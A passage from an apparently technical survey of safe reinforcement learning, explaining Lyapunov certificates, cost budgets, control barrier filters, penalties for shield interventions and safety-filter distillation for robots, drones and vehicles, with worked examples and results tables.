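$$v(\text{next state}) < v(s) \quad \text{for every } s \neq 0 \text{ with } v(s) \le c.$$

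The agent does not know exactly where each step will lead, so it learns a statistical model of the system that gives a range for each prediction. Suppose that from a state at height 4 the model predicts a next height between 3.2 and 3.8. The step goes downhill in every case, and the state passes. From a state at height 9 the prediction is between 8.1 and 9.6, so that state fails until more data narrow the range. (The program checks a grid of points and demands an extra margin to cover the gaps between them.)

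The agent then collects data inside the certified region, preferably where the model is least certain, and takes only actions predicted to keep it there. If it reaches the edge, it switches to its current policy, which steers it back. Each new measurement narrows the predictions, including those for nearby states, so the program can improve the policy and certify a larger region. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) had already widened the region for a fixed controller in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, and the 2017 method also changes the controller.

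In the test, the agent had to balance a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to bring it back upright once it tilted past a certain angle. The agent's initial model had the wrong mass and no friction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and after 50 measurements the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one while still lying within the true region of attraction.

The certificate applies to the policy running by itself. There is no filter to remove at deployment, and the policy is guaranteed to recover within the region, unlike an agent trained behind a filter. The guarantee assumes no random disturbances, so it does not cover a gust that pushes the pendulum out of the region.

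The agent never visits states outside the region, but it still learns something about them. The method assumes that the system's behavior changes smoothly between nearby states, so measurements near the edge also narrow down how the system can behave just past it. The policy update covers a grid over the whole state space, so the policy also trains on predicted outcomes in states the agent has never visited. Those predictions become less certain with distance from the data.

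Some states outside the proven region are unrecoverable because the motor is too weak. From others the policy would recover, but the program cannot yet prove it, and the method does not establish which states are which. The recoverable but unproven states resemble those that a cautious shield keeps out of an agent's training, except that this set shrinks as data come in.

Such strong results depend on the problem being small. The pendulum has only two state variables, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. To learn faster, Berkenkamp and colleagues also used narrower prediction ranges in the experiment than their theory requires, so the guarantee held with high probability for each state separately but not for all states at once.

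### What a budget does to the coverage gap

A positive budget allows failures, and the critic can learn from them what dangerous actions lead to. An agent that may hit four bombs per episode can hit thousands in a few thousand episodes and have many near misses. Even a budget of 0.01 failures per episode permits about 100 failures in 10,000 episodes.

But the agent has no incentive to fail less often than the budget allows unless failing also lowers its reward. The agent from the six-cell example, which fell in about 2.6% of episodes on the wet floor, would satisfy a budget of 0.03 falls per episode. Because the budget limits the average number of failures, incompetence in a rarely visited state barely counts against it.

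The distribution of slack can make this worse. Chow and colleagues looked for the slack with the largest total across all states and found that the solution gives all of it to the state the baseline visits least. If the delivery robot had 0.8 bumps left in its budget and reached its least-visited corridor on one trip in 100, that corridor would get a slack of $0.8/0.01 = 80$ bumps, which would permit almost any behavior there. The average stays within the budget because $80 \times 0.01 = 0.8$, but the agent is least constrained where it has the least practice. Chow and colleagues' learning algorithms avoid this by giving every state the same slack.

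Parameter projection has a similar weakness because it averages the condition over a batch. Suppose 1% of the states in a batch are close to an obstacle and exceed their slack by 0.5, while the other 99% stay 0.01 below theirs. The average, $0.005 - 0.0099$, is below zero, so the update passes.

How a budget of zero affects coverage depends on when it applies. If the agent must satisfy it throughout training, it sees no failures, so its experience has a gap like the one a perfect shield leaves. If only the final policy must satisfy it, the agent can fail any number of times while learning. Wagner and colleagues take the second approach and train in simulation, where failures do no harm.

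Even then, the learning algorithm may steer the agent away from the states where it most needs practice. In a small example from Wagner and colleagues, the agent earns its reward by entering a certain state, where one action may cause a failure and the other is harmless. The best policy enters every time and takes the harmless action. But CPO with a zero budget first reduces the cost as fast as possible, and while the agent might still choose the wrong action, entering the state more often would increase the cost. The probability of entering therefore never rises. If the untrained policy enters 20% of the time, the agent can never earn more than 20% of the best reward.

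In this example, the agent avoids a state it could have learned to handle, even though no shield blocks its actions. Wagner and colleagues address this by requiring each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to learn the harmless action. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that an idealised version of this rule converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best reward available at that cost.

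### When the cost estimate is wrong

When a problem is large or has no known model, the Lyapunov condition relies on a critic that estimates future costs. The critic's estimates are worst for actions the agent has seldom taken, and a new policy may take those actions more often.

Suppose the delivery robot has taken 20 shortcuts and bumped into something only once, which happens by luck about 6% of the time. It then estimates 0.05 bumps per shortcut instead of 0.2, and the condition becomes $(p - 0.1) \times 0.05 \le 0.08$. Every value of $p$ up to 1 satisfies this, but a robot that takes every shortcut averages 2 bumps per trip, twice its budget. The extra bumps soon correct the estimate, but by then the robot has broken the constraint. The danger is greater for rarer failures. If a shortcut led to a crash once in 1,000 attempts, the robot would see no crashes in 20 attempts 98% of the time.

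Sikchi and colleagues measured this effect in a simple task where a point moves around a plane. The fewer samples they used to estimate costs, the more often CPO and the safety layer exceeded the budget. Their method, LBPO, was less sensitive to the number of samples. It adds a penalty to each policy update that grows to infinity as the expected extra cost approaches the slack, so the policy usually stays far enough below the budget that a moderate error does not push it over.

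They also compared six methods on simulated robots that had to reach goals or push boxes among hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The table averages their results over the eight tasks with the two simpler robots. On four tasks with a four-legged robot, none of the methods that took costs into account learned the tasks, so their low violation rates there mean little. A policy counts as unsafe if its average cost exceeds the budget.

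| Method | Unsafe policies during training | Range across tasks | Final return, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | nearly 100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 53% | 39–61% | 47% |
| CPO | 55% | 10–89% | 21% |
| Safety layer of Chow and colleagues | 49% | 12–98% | 30% |
| Recovery only | 68% | 19–94% | 45% |
| LBPO | 6% | 0–34% | 38% |

The "recovery only" method ignores costs until a policy exceeds the budget, then ignores the reward until the cost is back below it. CPO and the safety layer contain a similar recovery rule. Since the recovery-only method did about as well as these two methods, Sikchi and colleagues conclude that the rule can explain most of the two methods' safety. The averages support a weaker conclusion, because the recovery-only method got more reward but also had more unsafe policies. Sikchi and colleagues also had to rebuild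 the safety layer because the original code was unavailable, and the original may have worked better.

These numbers describe training, and Sikchi and colleagues report no separate violation rates for the finished policies. The numbers also leave out some early failures, because they first trained each agent purely to reduce costs, to obtain a safe baseline, and that training can break the budget. LBPO's low rate therefore does not show that an agent can learn about hazards without touching them. Even a policy that counts as safe may incur a cost of 25 in every episode.

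### Recent work

Wagner and colleagues report that their method achieved high safety and good task performance on simulated robot tasks, whereas CPO with a zero budget often produced safe policies that achieved little. This agrees with their small example, in which the pressure to reduce cost first keeps the agent from learning the task.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, reverse the usual order of shielding by adding the filter after training. During training, the robot arm's policy receives a penalty for actions that would not reduce a learned Lyapunov function $V$ fast enough, but it still experiences the consequences of those actions. At deployment, a filter corrects every action that violates this condition. On a simulated two-joint arm, the method reduced tracking error by 41% with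 ordinary friction and by 24% with strong friction. The learned certificate accounted for most of the gain.

The guarantee still depends on the learned parts being accurate in the states the arm visits. An error in the model of the arm's motion reduces the safety margin by up to that error multiplied by the steepness of $V$. With the constants in the paper, which Cirrincione and Fagiolini call conservative, the steepness can reach about 600, so a model error of 0.01 could reduce the margin by as much as 6. In some states, no motor command changes how fast $V$ falls, so the filter has no safe action unless the arm is already settling by itself.

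## Penalising the actions a shield blocks

A shielded agent loses little by proposing a dangerous action, because the shield replaces that action with a harmless one. The simplest remedy is to keep the shield on during training and penalise the agent each time the shield intervenes. In the six-cell example, this penalty removed the effect of action aliasing, because the blocked step no longer looked almost as good as the correct move.

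Researchers disagree about whether to penalise an agent for actions its shield blocks. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) reports that some favour a penalty because it makes later interventions rarer, while others consider it detrimental. The effect depends largely on the penalty's form and size.

### Ways to charge for an intervention

Suppose a drone may fly at no more than 1 m/s and a filter reduces any faster proposal to that speed. With a constant penalty of 1 point, proposals of 1.5, 3 and 50 m/s all receive the same penalty. The critic learns that speeds above the limit are worse, but it can't learn that 3 m/s is closer to acceptable than 50 m/s. If the penalty is the square of the correction, the penalties are 0.25, 4 and 2,401 points. Slowing from 3 to 2.9 m/s reduces the penalty by 0.39 points, so the policy has a gradient to follow back to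 the limit.

Hamilton and colleagues tested a constant penalty in a study of 880 trained agents. In one task, a simulated spacecraft had to dock with another while a shield enforced a speed limit that fell as the two got closer. Docking earned 1 point and each intervention subtracted 0.001, so an agent that triggered the shield at all 1,000 steps of an episode lost 1 point. With one type of shield and the learning algorithm PPO, agents trained without the penalty docked in 92% of tests with the shield and 34% without it. Agents trained with the penalty docked in 73% and 46%. In a three-dimensional version of the task, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with the shield (89%) and without it (92%).

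Whether an agent came to depend on its shield varied with the random seed. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes dependence less likely but doesn't rule it out, and they did not test other penalty sizes. The most reliable agents in their study trained without a shield and were penalised for actual violations, but that method is unsuitable where violations are unacceptable.

A designer can also end the episode when the shield intervenes, so that the agent loses any reward it could still have earned. This only works if the remaining rewards are positive. An agent that loses a point at every step would trigger the shield on purpose to end the episode sooner. In a pendulum task where a fall ended the episode, Hamilton and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by adding 5 points to the reward at every step.

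### Control barrier functions

A penalty can also measure how far a proposal breaks the filter's own rule. In many filters, that rule comes from a control barrier function. Such a function $h$ is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe states. The filter lets $h$ fall, but no faster than a rate proportional to its current value:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

Suppose $h$ is the gap between a robot and an obstacle, and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. The robot may approach at up to 0.8 m/s when the gap is 0.4 metres, but only at up to 0.2 m/s when it is 0.1 metres. If the robot always approaches at the fastest permitted speed, a gap of 0.4 metres shrinks to about 5 centimetres after one second and never reaches zero.

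For a robot that sets its velocity $v$ directly, the rate of change of $h$ is $a^{\top}v$, where $a = \nabla h$ is the direction in which $h$ rises fastest. With $b = -\alpha h$, the filter leaves $v$ alone if $a^{\top}v \ge b$. Otherwise it executes the nearest velocity that meets the condition:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{b - a^{\top}v}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\, a.$$

Suppose the obstacle lies straight ahead, in the $x$ direction, with a gap of 0.4 metres. Then $a = (-1, 0)$ and $b = -0.8$. The policy proposes $v = (1.5, 0.6)$, which means 1.5 m/s forwards and 0.6 m/s to the side. Since $a^{\top}v = -1.5$ is below $-0.8$, the proposal breaks the condition by 0.7, and the filter executes

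$$v_{\text{safe}} = (1.5, 0.6) + 0.7 \times (-1, 0) = (0.8, 0.6).$$

The robot slows down in the direction of the obstacle and keeps its sideways speed.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that barrier functions are easy to use but that finding a valid one is hard, because motors and brakes have limits. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a cliff 30 metres away needs 40 metres to stop. If $h$ is the distance to the edge, $d$, and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the car may approach at up to 30 m/s, so it passes the check and goes over. A valid choice is $h = d - v^2/(2b_{\max})$, the distance left over after full braking, where $v$ is the car's speed and $b_{\max}$ is the strongest braking rate. This $h$ is already negative at 30 metres.

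In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, five filters that looked only one step ahead still let simulated cars collide between 0.25 and 1.22 times per kilometre. Every collision came after a moment when no available steering or braking command satisfied the filter's condition. Filters that checked whether the cars could still brake to a stop prevented all collisions.

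### Separating the filter from the penalty

CBF-RL, the method of Yang and colleagues, combines a barrier-function filter with a penalty during training and removes the filter afterwards. The penalty has two parts:

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min(a^{\top}v - b,\, 0) + \left(e^{-\lVert v - v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2/\sigma^2} - 1\right).$$

The first part grows with the size of the violation. The second depends on the distance between the proposed and the executed action and never subtracts more than 1. In the example above, with $\sigma = 0.5$, the two parts are −0.7 and −0.86. Yang and colleagues multiplied the sum by 100 in their navigation task, so this proposal would be penalised 156 points, whereas a step straight towards the goal at full speed earned 20.

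In that task, a simulated robot had to cross a flat area with randomly placed obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained four versions of the agent and tested each in 1,000 new environments:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

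When agents trained with the filter were tested with it on, the penalty made no visible difference. When they were tested with it off, the penalty raised success from 38.7% to 92.7%. The filter added almost nothing to this, since an agent trained with the penalty alone scored 91.9%, and chance could easily produce a gap of 0.8 points in 1,000 tests. The filter did prevent collisions during training and make learning faster. But an agent trained with the filter and no penalty did worse without the filter than an agent trained with neither.

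The filter seemed somewhat more useful when Yang and colleagues added random noise to the robot's motion. Agents trained with both the filter and the penalty scored 91.7% when tested without the filter, against 87.6% for agents trained with the penalty alone. The difference is larger than chance in the test environments would explain, but the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs.

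The agent with neither protection is also a weak baseline. It lost only 1 point for a crash, plus whatever progress it could still have made, so raising the collision penalty to a sensible size might have closed part of the gap. Even the best agent without a filter failed in 7.3% of environments, about seven times as often as it did with the filter on.

*BarrierFormer* (2026) re-implements CBF-RL for comparison with another method. Its version keeps the filter running at deployment and penalises the robot only when $h$ is negative, which means the robot has already left the safe set. If the filter works, this rarely happens, so the penalty gives the agent little reason to stop proposing unsafe actions.

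### The humanoid robot

Yang and colleagues ran two kinds of test on their humanoid, a Unitree G1, without a filter. In the first, an operator gave velocity commands that would have driven the robot into obstacles. The robot located the obstacles with a depth camera and changed its speed and direction to avoid them.

On stairs, the robot could not see the steps and relied on sensing its own joints and motion. The barrier function was the distance between the swinging foot and the front of the next step, so the penalty discouraged the robot from stubbing its toes. It climbed wooden stairs with 14-centimetre steps, two concrete staircases outdoors, and indoor stairs with steps 30 centimetres high. On the high stairs, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when it used a policy trained without the filter and penalty.

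These tests show that a penalised policy can work on real hardware without its filter, but they don't show how reliably, because the paper doesn't report the number of attempts or failures. The stair-climbing policy was also trained with a modified reward for lifting the feet and an extra penalty for the force on the swinging foot. Either change could account for some of the improvement.

### Ending the episode in a surrogate problem

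*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, a method with a guarantee for deployment without a shield. When the agent proposes an action that is too risky, a backup policy takes over and steers it to safety. In the data given to the learning algorithm, the episode instead jumps to an absorbing state, a fictitious state the agent can never leave, with a one-time penalty of $R$ points and no reward afterwards. Because the data leave out the rescue, the agent can't learn to credit its own actions with the backup policy's success.

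The shield compares two estimates of the probability of failure. $\bar Q(s,a)$ is the estimate if the agent takes action $a$ and the backup policy $\mu$ continues from there, and $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is the estimate if the backup takes over at once. The shield intervenes if

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta.$$

If the backup would fail 2% of the time and the proposed action raises this to 10%, the increase exceeds a threshold $\eta$ of 5%, so the shield intervenes. If the backup is certain to fail, no action can raise the risk, so the shield stays inactive and the agent can explore. A rule that blocked every action with a high absolute risk would intervene here without making the agent any safer.

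Until the first intervention, the surrogate problem and the real one are identical. Suppose a policy triggers the shield with probability $p$. Replacing its blocked proposals with permitted ones would gain at least $pR$ points, because no reward is negative. So if the policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the surrogate problem, $p$ is at most $\varepsilon/R$. Without the shield, the policy behaves differently only in those cases, which gives

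$$\Pr(\text{failure without shield}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{failure with shield}) + \frac{\varepsilon}{R}.$$

Both probabilities give less weight to failures far in the future, just as the return gives less weight to later rewards. The probability of failure with the shield is close to the backup's if the threshold is low and the risk estimates are accurate.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the penalty $R$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the return can reach 100 points. A policy within 1 point of the best would usually count as excellent, but if $R = 1$, the bound allows it an extra failure probability of 100%, which is no guarantee. If $R = 100$, the bound allows 1%.

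The larger penalty weakens a second guarantee, which limits how much return the agent gives up. Compared with a policy $\pi^*$ that would trigger the shield with probability $P(\pi^*)$, the loss is at most

$$\left(R + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon.$$

If the best safe policy would trigger the shield 5% of the time, the possible loss is about 6 points for $R = 1$ and 11 points for $R = 100$.

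Wagener and colleagues assume that failure is permanent and earns no reward, and that the backup policy, if followed from the starting state, is likely to keep the agent safe. The learning algorithm doesn't need a model of the environment. However, the shield must leave the agent at least one permitted action in every state where it blocks any. Otherwise, an agent could accept the penalty in order to earn 50 points on the way to a state where every action is blocked.

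An experiment with a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, suggests that this condition matters in practice. The robot earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. One shield, a simple rule based on the predicted height after the next action, prevented every violation during training, but the finished policies were consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left some states with no permitted action. Shields that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were consistently safe without them. These policies earned returns similar to those of constrained policy optimization, with far fewer violations during training.

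### How large the penalty has to be

An appendix to *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* varies the penalty for the half-cheetah. Larger penalties made the deployed robot safer and lowered its return, as the two bounds suggest. With the simple height rule, the agent learned to be safe only when the penalty was relatively large.

The drone study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues shows that this choice can sharply affect the result. They trained agents with every combination of three changes: filtering the agent's actions, subtracting a multiple of the squared correction from its reward, and starting every episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe path. They then tested the agents with the filter on. All three changes together gave the highest return, the fastest learning and the fewest violations during training. The safe starting states alone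 also sped up learning considerably.

They then kept all three changes and varied the weight of the penalty. The highest possible score was 250:

| Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, a weight of 10 scores 3 points lower than a weight of 1, but without the filter it scores 180 points higher. Anyone who tuned the weight with the filter on would therefore choose 1 and get a drone that could hardly fly without it. A correction that subtracts 0.1 points at a weight of 1 subtracts 1 point at a weight of 10, which is the most the drone can earn in a step.

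The scores measure how closely the drone followed its path. Without the filter, all the agents broke some of the limits on position, speed or tilt, although those with larger penalties did so less often. At a weight of 10, the unfiltered scores also varied more than three times as much as the filtered ones. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the filter on even after training with a penalty.

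A designer can set a limit on unsafe proposals instead of choosing a penalty weight. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) keeps a filter on during training and limits the "imaginary" violations that would have occurred without it. This gives the agent a safety target for its own proposals, whether or not the filter changes them.

### Penalties for drivers that have already crashed

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* reports one of the clearest improvements from a proportional penalty. Its driving policies collided often, so the researchers trained them further with a filter that prevented every collision and a penalty for each correction. When the policies then drove without the filter, collisions fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. The number of cars reaching their exits rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the policies did not avoid collisions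 by keeping the cars still. The same amount of further training with an ordinary safety reward and no filter reduced collisions only to 0.59 per kilometre.

But these policies had first trained without any filter, crashing more than twice per kilometre, so they already had experience of dangerous states when the penalty began. An agent shielded from the start would lack that experience. The researchers also did not test the filter without the penalty, so their experiment, unlike CBF-RL's, can't separate the effects of the two.

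The study also compared two penalties that differed only in their lookahead, using policies trained from scratch without a filter. With a penalty for breaking the barrier condition at the next step, the cars had 0.71 collisions per kilometre on the roads used in training. With a penalty for actions after which they could no longer brake safely to a standstill, they had 0.05. The earlier penalty worked better here, which counts against the idea that the informed shields in Snake failed simply because their penalties came too soon.

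On a road layout the policies had not seen, however, collisions rose from 0.05 to 0.59 per kilometre even with the better penalty.

### Timid agents and unvisited states

A penalty can make an agent too cautious to finish its task. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for going through a narrow doorway. Early in training its movements are imprecise, and the shield corrects it three times on each attempt. If the penalty is 2 points per correction, the robot still gains 4 points by going through. If the penalty is 4 points, the robot loses 2 points and does better by staying where it is. With practice it could learn to pass without any corrections, but it may stop trying before then.

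An overcautious shield causes a more lasting problem, because the penalty also teaches the agent to avoid the safe actions that the shield blocks, and the agent keeps avoiding them after the shield is gone. The loss of return in SAILR's second bound comes from this. The loss needn't be large, though. In the vehicle study, the policies with the better penalty drove more slowly during training than the others, but about as many cars reached their exits.

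Tuning the penalty can reduce timidity, but no penalty gives the agent experience of states it never enters, such as cell 1 in the six-cell example. SAILR's guarantee assumes that the environment stays the same, so it doesn't cover a slip into that cell if the floor only gets wet after training.

A penalty can even widen the coverage gap. If the car loses points each time its shield brakes 50 metres from the cliff, it learns to brake earlier and no longer comes near the 50-metre mark. The habit of braking may carry over to the next ten metres towards the cliff, where the car could still stop. That would be an improvement on a car that had learned only to drive on. But if the habit doesn't carry over, training won't correct the mistake, because both the shield and the penalty keep the car away from that stretch.

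## Supplying the near-catastrophe states a shield keeps out

An agent can practise braking close to a cliff without a real car or cliff. An engineer can start a simulated car past the point where the shield normally brakes, query the shield about such positions, use records of earlier crashes, or train a model to predict what would happen. These substitutes help only if the states they provide resemble those the car will reach on its own.

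### Querying the filter at invented states

Gadipudi and colleagues train their robots with a filter that prevents collisions, and they use separate remedies for action aliasing and the coverage gap.

When the filter slows a robot from 1.5 to 0.8 m/s, soft actor-critic (SAC) attributes the result to the 1.5 m/s action. To counter this aliasing, Gadipudi and colleagues replace SAC with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline reinforcement learning method, and train the policy only on executed actions. IQL attributes the result to 0.8 m/s and never has to estimate the value of an action that is missing from the replay buffer. It learns a value $V$ for each observation, weighting its errors so that $V$ is closer to the results of the better recorded actions. The policy then copies the executed actions, with more weight on those whose estimated value $Q$ exceeds $V$. Transitions where the filter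 made a large correction get up to six times the usual weight, so the policy trains more on where to brake.

Copying executed actions can't cover states that never occur in the buffer. At every update, the training program therefore draws another 256 states and queries the filter there:

- 40% are invented. They keep the obstacles and goals of a stored state but place robots within 60 centimetres of an obstacle, a wall or one another, heading towards it.
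- 30% come from the buffer unchanged.
- 30% come from the buffer with random shifts in the robots' positions, with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres.

In each state $x$, a simple controller heads for the goal, with a sideways component so that robots don't get stuck, and the filter corrects its action. The result, $y(x)$, is the label the policy learns to reproduce. With $n$ robots, observations $o_i$ and a largest permitted action $u_{\max}$, the loss is

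$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert \pi(o_i) - y_i(x)\rVert^2}{u_{\max}^2}\right],$$

where $D$ is the mixture of states above. Gadipudi and colleagues call this step off-support safety-filter distillation, because it transfers the filter's behavior to the policy in states outside the data.

No robot moves during this step, so it can't cause an accident. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues proposed to address compounding error in imitation learning, also relies on an expert to give the right action in unfamiliar states. But it finds those states by letting the learner act, which could cause the collisions the filter is meant to prevent.

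Distillation needs a shield that produces a useful action even in states it never allows. This filter does, because its constraint $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ still applies when $h$ is negative, and then requires the robot to retreat. The shield in the six-cell example would not help, since it only blocks moves into cell 1 and has no action for an agent already there. Formal shields have the same limitation outside their winning region, where no action meets their condition.

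### From training loss to collision probability

The policy never copies the filter perfectly, so Gadipudi and colleagues work out how much harm an imperfect copy can do. Let $e$ be the distance between the policy's joint action and the label. The definition of the loss gives $\mathbb{E}[e^2] \le n\,u_{\max}^2\,L$. Since the label satisfies the filter's constraint, an action that differs from it by $e$ can violate the constraint for an obstacle by at most $e$. The violation $\nu$ therefore satisfies $\nu \le e$. (For a pair of robots, where both may err, the limit is $\sqrt{2}\,e$.)

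The next link runs from the violation to the distance $h$, which is zero at the edge of the safety margin and $-\rho$ at contact. For robots that set their velocity directly,

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)\,h_t - \Delta t\,\nu_t.$$

The filter lets $h$ shrink at a rate of at most $\alpha h$, and the policy exceeds that rate by $\nu_t$. The inequality holds exactly over a whole time step because the distance to a round obstacle is a convex function of position, so a straight move never ends closer to the obstacle than calculated.

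In the experiments with these robots, $\alpha$ was 3 per second, a step lasted 0.05 seconds and the margin around obstacles was 75 millimetres. Suppose a robot starts at the edge of the margin and exceeds the permitted speed by 0.15 m/s at every step. Each step adds 7.5 millimetres of intrusion. If these errors simply added up, the robot would use up the margin in ten steps, or half a second. But the factor $1 - \alpha\,\Delta t = 0.85$ removes 15% of the existing intrusion each time, because the constraint demands a faster retreat the deeper the robot is. The intrusion grows from 7.5 to 13.9 to 19.3 millimetres and levels off at 50. Summing the steps gives the limit of $\bar\nu/\alpha$ mentioned earlier, for a policy whose violation never exceeds $\bar\nu$:

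$$h_t \;\ge\; -\Delta t\,\bar\nu \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}(1-\alpha\,\Delta t)^k \;\ge\; -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha},$$

however long the robot drives. It can't touch the obstacle as long as $\nu$ stays below $\alpha\rho$, here 0.225 m/s.

The last step is the earlier collision bound, $C\,\mathbb{E}_D[\nu^2]/(\alpha\rho)^2$. The coverage constant $C$ could be infinite if $D$ came only from the buffer, but here the designers choose $D$ and can include the dangerous states.

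The resulting bound is weak. For one policy trained with five robots and four obstacles, the root mean square of $\nu$ on the query states was 0.05 m/s, or 22% of the limit, and the measured $C$ for obstacles was at most 0.83. The bound then allows a collision probability of about 4% per obstacle at every step. This guarantees nothing over an episode of up to 1,000 steps, although the policy collided in only 0.7% of episodes. A bound derived from the training loss is even looser, because the loss only implies that the root mean square of $\nu$ is at most 0.49 m/s, more than twice the limit.

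Gadipudi and colleagues say that the training loss certifies the finished policy's safety, but with these values the chain certifies very little. It does explain why a policy that copies the filter more closely should collide less, and the ranking it predicts held up. Across 21 policies for robots of this kind, the training loss and the collision rate had a rank correlation of 0.86.

The guarantee is even weaker for robots that have momentum and are controlled through acceleration. The bound for them has an extra term that can use up almost the whole margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on experiments to measure the robots' safety.

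### What the ablation separates

In the main experiment, three robots with momentum crossed an arena with four obstacles, each observing only what was within three metres. Gadipudi and colleagues trained five versions, then removed the filter and ran each for 300 episodes. They also ran the same policies on a team of 16 robots with two obstacles.

| Training | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
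|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation alone | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| IQL and distillation (full method) | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Learning from executed actions cut collisions from 98.3% to 8.0% without adding any near-collision states, so aliasing accounts for most of the failure in this scene. The remaining 8% is a rough estimate of how often the coverage gap causes collisions for a policy that already behaves well in familiar states. The estimate is probably low for real robots, because nothing in the simulation pushes a robot over the boundary. Simulated robots cross it only through their own mistakes, which IQL makes rarer.

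The rows with distillation can't isolate the coverage gap, because distillation fixes both problems. Nearly a third of its query states come straight from the buffer, and in these already visited states the policy learns the right action from the filter's label. That would explain why SAC with distillation had no collisions even though its critic still learned from aliased data. Querying the filter only at states inside the margin would separate the two effects, but the ablation doesn't include that version.

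Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the failures in the test with 16 robots to the lack of crowded near-collision states in the buffer. Part of this gap comes from the size of the training team, because three robots can't form a crowd of 16 with or without a filter.

Distillation alone was as safe as the full method with three robots and safer with 16. Reinforcement learning improves performance, because distillation can only imitate a filtered, hand-written controller. In the training scene, which had three robots, giving distillation a fifth of its usual weight raised the share of goals reached from 93.4% to 97.9%, still with no collisions. With 16 robots, the same change raised collisions from 7% to 36%, which testing only in the training scene would not reveal.

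### More robots, narrow gaps and real drones

With local sensing, the full method had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, which covered one or three robots, two or four obstacles, and robots with and without momentum. A small collision rate could still produce that result. Policies trained on teams of three robots with momentum also had no collisions in larger teams of up to eight. With 20 robots at random starting points, 3.3% of episodes had a collision.

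Gadipudi and colleagues compared their method with CBF-RL, which Yang and colleagues designed for single robots and which relies on a reward penalty. The two methods performed about equally well with one robot. In tests with three robots that had momentum and local sensing, CBF-RL collided in 23% of episodes among two obstacles and 44% among four, where it reached only 11% of its goals. Even with the filter on, it reached few goals among four obstacles, because every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something and the penalty discourages that. The comparison may understate what CBF-RL can do, since Gadipudi and colleagues had to adapt it to teams and tried only three penalty weights, with one training run each.

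Policies that observed the whole arena did worse than those with local sensing. With three robots and four obstacles, they still collided in 7.3% of episodes without momentum and 8.3% with it. Every collision was with an obstacle, and happened when a robot cut into the margin in a narrow gap between two obstacles. The local policies waited instead, and reached 4 to 6% fewer goals. Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer, but their parameter sweep suggests that the difference came from the network, because the local policy's network had no collisions even with unlimited range. That network receives the distance and direction to each object in the form the filter uses, while the full-observation policies used a plainer network that had to work these out from positions. In a harder scene with eight obstacles, a single full-observation policy collided in 98% of episodes,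 so distillation doesn't guarantee a good copy of the filter.

The flights with real drones took place in a scaled-down arena at half speed. Cameras tracked the drones' positions, and a computer on the ground ran the policies. Eight flights used full observation, three of them with virtual obstacles. Ten used local sensing, two of them with five drones instead of three. The only contact happened with local sensing, when two drones met in an opening in a tight row of obstacles and the policy steered them into each other. This type of policy had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes but had one collision in its ten real flights, in a layout that was probably harder than most of those in training.

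### Learning from recorded failures

Distillation needs a filter that someone can write as a formula. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead uses recordings of constraint violations to teach the agent which situations are dangerous before it begins its task.

The researchers staged most of these violations. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a gripper had to lift one block without toppling the others, they added noise to its movements near the blocks. They used a similar approach with a real surgical robot arm, recording 6,000 transitions that included 649 violations. The method therefore involves accidents, but under controlled conditions.

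From the recordings, a safety critic learns to estimate the probability of a future violation, counting distant violations less:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{t}\, c_t\right],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if a violation occurs at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the first violation. A separate recovery policy learns to choose actions that lower this estimate. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts in its place. Both the critic and the recovery policy keep learning during the task.

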